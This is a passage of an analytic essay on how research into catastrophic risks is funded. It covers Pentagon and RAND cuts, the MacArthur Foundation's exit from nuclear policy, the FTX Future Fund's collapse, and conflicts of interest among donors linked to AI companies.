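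The office's fate is unclear. In June 2026 the OSD Historical Office (2026), which keeps the Pentagon's records of senior posts, listed Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions. But *Office of Net Assessment*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the Pentagon restored the office with a smaller budget.

The closure matters for research on catastrophic risk because the office looked 20 or 30 years ahead and could have commissioned a study on the loss of control over AI, which no command is responsible for. Few others in the Pentagon have a reason to commission one, and closing the office saved little money.

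### RAND's layoffs

RAND laid off 192 people in October 2025, more than 11 percent of its workforce. A spokesman described this as "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago" and did not mention federal cuts (Casuso 2025, *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*).

The accounts suggest that rising costs were at least as important as lost contracts. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that revenue from contracts and grants was about $426 million in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, while expenses rose 17 percent, from $464.5 million to $544.4 million. Federal agencies provided 92 percent of RAND's American contract and grant revenue in 2025, so managers may also have been preparing for cuts that had not yet happened.

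Gifts did not prevent the layoffs, although contributions nearly tripled, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million. (The accounts classify gifts differently from RAND's public funding summary.) About three-quarters of the 2025 contributions came with restrictions on when or how RAND could spend them. RAND could not, for example, use a gift restricted to AI research to pay a military logistics analyst whose next task order did not arrive.

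Other FFRDCs also shrank. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced about 550 layoffs that October, 11 percent of its staff, according to The California Tech's *Further JPL Layoffs Amid Continued NASA Uncertainty* (2025). JPL's director called the layoffs a reorganization to secure the laboratory's future. The White House had proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24 percent.

### Whether fear changes the research

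MITRE offers the clearest evidence that the cuts changed a center's work. Peters said openly that the company was turning toward the new administration's priorities. This was not improper in itself, since an FFRDC exists to serve its sponsors, but it shows how a change of government can move a center's researchers from one subject to another without anyone suppressing a report.

RAND tried to protect its position with the Department of Homeland Security by hiring the lobbying firm Mercury Public Affairs to work on "issues related to homeland security research." It ended the arrangement on May 1, 2026, according to Legis1. One of the lobbyists had been a senior adviser to Trump's 2024 campaign. Legis1 puts the total payments at about $538,000, but the quarterly payments it lists add up to $400,000.

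Legis1 also interprets a RAND brochure about how its FFRDCs save money as an effort to win over a skeptical administration. That is doubtful because RAND published the brochure, *Saving the Government Money* (2025), on January 15, five days before Trump took office. RAND's *Improving Government Efficiency* describes it as a long-running publication. In any case, advertising and lobbying are not evidence that a researcher dropped a topic or softened a conclusion. Testing that would require comparing the studies researchers proposed before and after the cuts, but centers do not publish rejected proposals.

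A more recent order could affect what centers tell Congress. In late 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with it on those requests, according to an item in Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. It is unclear whether the order covers FFRDCs. If it does, a committee that asked RAND about an unpublished study, as Waxman's committee asked the Army about the Iraq report, could have to deal with the White House first.

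## When a foundation leaves a field

In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of research on nuclear weapons policy, emailed its grantees to say that it was winding down its nuclear program. It had supported such work since the 1980s. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, staff held video calls to answer questions, and grantees had about three years to prepare. The Pentagon gave JASON's managers at MITRE three days. But MacArthur chose to give that much notice, and its grantees had no more say in its decision than JASON's scientists had in the Pentagon's.

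### How much of the field MacArthur paid for

Estimates of MacArthur's share of private spending on nuclear issues range from about a third to nearly half. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, puts the total at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave $15 million, or 32 percent. By its own count, MacArthur gave about $17.5 million a year from October 2014 to June 2020, which would be 37 percent of Toma's total. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the largest grantees, has cited a MacArthur estimate of around 45 percent.

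If a donor that supplies a fraction *s* of a field's money leaves, the other donors have to increase their giving by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep the total the same. That increase is 47 percent on Toma's figures and 82 percent on the highest estimate. Few foundations can do that at short notice.

Some small organizations depended on MacArthur for about a quarter of their income. The Arms Control Association received $400,000 in general support toward an annual budget of $1.6 million, according to its *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stood to lose $335,000 a year from a budget of about $1.2 million, its director wrote in a fundraising letter (Tierney 2021, in *‘A big blow’*).

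### The evaluation behind the decision

The nuclear program was one of MacArthur's "Big Bets", large efforts with a time limit and a measurable goal. It aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate the stockpiles. MacArthur wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. It hired the consulting firm ORS Impact to measure progress.

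The firm's report, *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), credits the grantees with contributing to the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on running Navy submarines on uranium less suitable for bombs. It also credits them with keeping experts and officials from rival countries talking. But most of this work only slowed a decline. The United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and a major missile treaty with Russia, and the evaluators judged the whole system considerably weaker than when the program began. They saw no "clear line of sight" to either of the goals that had deadlines.

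The evaluators did not blame the limited progress entirely on the strategy. They thought the political situation, gaps in their own data or flaws in the program's logic might explain it. They also listed opportunities for more work, such as supporting the Non-Proliferation Treaty and preparing rules for new kinds of reactors. The MacArthur Foundation has said the evaluation was one of several inputs to its review and not a judgment on the grantees or the wider field.

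MacArthur's managers said they left because of the missing line of sight (Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*). Personnel changes may have made leaving easier. The president who had created the Big Bets left in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear program, moved to another funder in 2020. The new president, John Palfrey, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation must end programs to change with the times.

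The Arms Control Association was puzzled that MacArthur did not simply choose a more achievable nuclear goal. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, objected more broadly that large problems need steady management and that every year without a disaster is a success for the work's funders (Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*).

Krepon's standard is too generous, because a useless program would pass it in any year without a nuclear war. MacArthur's is too strict, because even a very useful program could fail it. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and good research lowers it to 0.9 percent. Over a decade, the chance of a war falls from 9.6 to 8.6 percent. That would be an enormous achievement for $150 million. But the decade would probably pass without a war either way, so nobody could observe the difference. An evaluator has to look at treaties and stockpiles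 instead, and these depend mostly on governments.

When the government reviews an FFRDC, it at least starts by asking whether it still needs the center, whereas MacArthur asked whether it could reach its goal in time. The world had become more dangerous since 2015, which made the research more necessary but the goal harder to reach, so under MacArthur's test the greater danger was a reason to leave. Other foundations had reasoned similarly. According to the Wilson Center, W. Alton Jones, Ford and later Hewlett left the field because they saw little measurable effect on policy or little chance of one.

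### What happened to the grantees

MacArthur spent about $30 million as it left the field. The largest part, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten established organizations. By 2024 nearly half of them had found some replacement money, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Most were still worried about keeping up their work. A couple thought they or the field were in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

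Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The 2024 evaluation provides some support for this. A few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of funding. But the evaluation's summary doesn't include a count of departures, and grantees had a good reason to emphasize their need for money. Tierney, who wrote to supporters in 2021 "with considerable urgency", later told Inside Philanthropy that his center was "very stable". The center was still publishing in November 2026.

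MacArthur also used its last grants to fund research that a nuclear-armed government has little reason to support. It gave five organizations $4.3 million for work challenging deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attacks. Two years was too short for much rigorous work, and the evaluators reported only "some progress". The grants also show that a donor can come close to choosing the answer as well as the question, because a researcher who concluded that deterrence works well would not have produced what MacArthur was paying for.

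### Whether the money came back

Other donors replaced some of the lost funding. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, expected to give around $10 million a year to nuclear security, and Toma calculated that this would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. In April 2025 a group of funders led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private donor in the field, announced commitments of about $10 million in total, rather than per year. Toma may have already counted part of this money, because Longview belongs to the group.

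Carnegie Corporation of New York announced seven grants worth $3.2 million in October 2025 (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025) and twenty more worth $8.2 million in January 2026 (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). Only eight of the twenty, worth about $3 million, came from the joint call for proposals. Carnegie had funded the field since 1983 and might have made many of the others anyway, so these announcements do not show that donors have closed the funding gap.

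The terms also changed. All seven October grants funded projects on how new technologies affect nuclear risk. The Arms Control Association and two partners received $500,000 to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. The subject is useful, but the association had lost unrestricted funding and could spend its share of this grant only on the project. RAND and the Atlantic Council received another $500,000 to study whether new technologies could strengthen deterrence without a large nuclear buildup. In the 1950s, RAND would probably have studied that question under its Air Force contract.

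MacArthur does not seem to have returned. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy that he expected the foundation to work on peace and security again, under a different strategy. In August 2026, when it published *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*, its website listed a newer Big Bet called "AI Opportunity".

### Money from governments and weapons makers

When a foundation leaves, the remaining funders become more influential even if they give no more than before. In nuclear policy, those funders include governments that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, and companies that build the weapons. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, studied this funding in *No such thing as a free donation* (2022).

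Egeland and Pelopidas looked up who funded some of the world's most influential foreign policy think tanks, including the Brookings Institution. Most were in Europe and the United States, but some were in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. They also interviewed people involved in giving and receiving the money, among them a sponsorship manager at a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems. The interviews covered censorship by funders, self-censorship by analysts, and how funding affects which questions are studied. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) emphasized the nuclear industry's efforts to silence its critics.

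This is better evidence than a donor list, because readers cannot see self-censorship in a published report. But the study looked at the think tanks at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether money from a missile maker makes analysts friendlier to missiles or missile makers give to think tanks that already favor missiles. The interviews can show that pressure exists, but not how common it is, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk and people who have adapted to their funders may not notice the pressure.

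A stronger study would follow the same organizations before and after their funding changed. Researchers could do this with the organizations MacArthur stopped funding, comparing what they published before 2021 with what they published later. They could then see whether publications changed more at organizations that turned to governments or contractors than at those that found another foundation.

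*Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, by Egeland and Pelopidas, is mainly about money from governments and industry, so its findings do not apply directly to foundations. Foundations usually don't sell weapons, though they may have strong opinions. Egeland and Pelopidas call for more openness about funding as a first step.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

MacArthur's grantees received the money they had been promised, but in 2022 many researchers working on AI and other catastrophic risks did not. The Future Fund, a grant program backed by Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. By the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million.

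On November 10, as FTX was failing, the fund's staff resigned together. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had to decide what to do with money they had already received, because it might rightfully belong to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, returned a $1.25 million grant.

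This was worse for grantees than a canceled government contract, since a contractor can normally recover the cost of work already done. It also affected organizations that had never taken FTX money. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on the long-term future while it considered how much more selective to be. It could expect more applicants for a smaller total pool of money. Both donors became harder to get money from in the same month, although each had seemed to offer grantees some protection against the other's decisions.

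### AI's main donor and the new ones

Open Philanthropy's priorities have also changed for reasons unrelated to a bankruptcy. In June 2024 it announced that Good Ventures, its main source of money, had decided to leave a handful of subjects that accounted for less than 5 percent of annual grants and did not plan to enter new fields in the near term. Moskovitz explained in an online discussion that his attention and reputation, like his money, were limited.

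Losing the grants mattered to some recipients, even though the sums were small for Good Ventures. That December, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that the affected areas included many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might be conscious. If he was right about the think tanks, the timing was unfortunate, because a Republican administration was about to take office and would be more likely to listen to them.

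Todd also estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety in 2024. If that is right, the other donors would have to more than double their giving to replace it, a larger increase than was needed to replace MacArthur, even by the highest estimate. There is no equally clear total for 2025 or 2026, and the share may have fallen as new donors arrived.

The new money could be much larger. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. That month MacArthur and nine other foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, work and other parts of life. The plan averages $100 million a year, about twice what all private donors had been giving to nuclear issues. But neither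 commitment is mainly for research on extinction or loss of control, so that research may remain almost as dependent on Good Ventures as before.

Donors linked to AI companies also have conflicts of interest that MacArthur did not have in nuclear policy. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees, the other large group of likely new donors, own shares in their company. A think tank that took their money might find it easy to study how to make AI safer, but much harder to conclude that governments should stop companies from training more powerful models. Egeland and Pelopidas's questions to weapons makers and their grantees would also be good questions for these donors and the think tanks they fund.

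### The case for relying on donors

Donors can act quickly. The Future Fund made hundreds of grants in about four months, while an Air Force general who proposes a core study in January waits until October for work to begin. The fund failed because of where its money came from, not because it chose research quickly.

Private donors can also pay for work that governments will not. Toma compares the $42 million a year she expected private donors to spend after MacArthur's exit with $63.4 billion a year in federal spending, and argues that someone outside government has to check what it does with nuclear weapons. Todd argues in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* that only philanthropists can fund some work, such as lobbying or policy proposals that should not come from one national government. Both advocate more giving, but the research on deterrence is a fair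 example of what they mean, because very few officials would pay outsiders to argue against the theory behind their own arsenal.

The last advantage is that when one donor declines or stops funding work, another can fund it. An analyst can take a proposal that does not interest one foundation to another, while an analyst at Project AIR FORCE has only one steering group to persuade. Carnegie and Longview replaced at least part of MacArthur's money without needing anyone's permission. Donors are much less able to replace one another when they share advisers, get their wealth from the same industry or all respond to the same shock, as in November 2022.

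An endowment can protect a grantee if the donor later changes its mind. Chang and colleagues mention an organization that proposed to use its last MacArthur grant to endow a nuclear policy fellowship permanently. But endowments are expensive, because one that pays out 4 percent a year must be 25 times as large as the annual budget it supports. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET averaged $15 million a year, so replacing them would take an endowment of $375 million.
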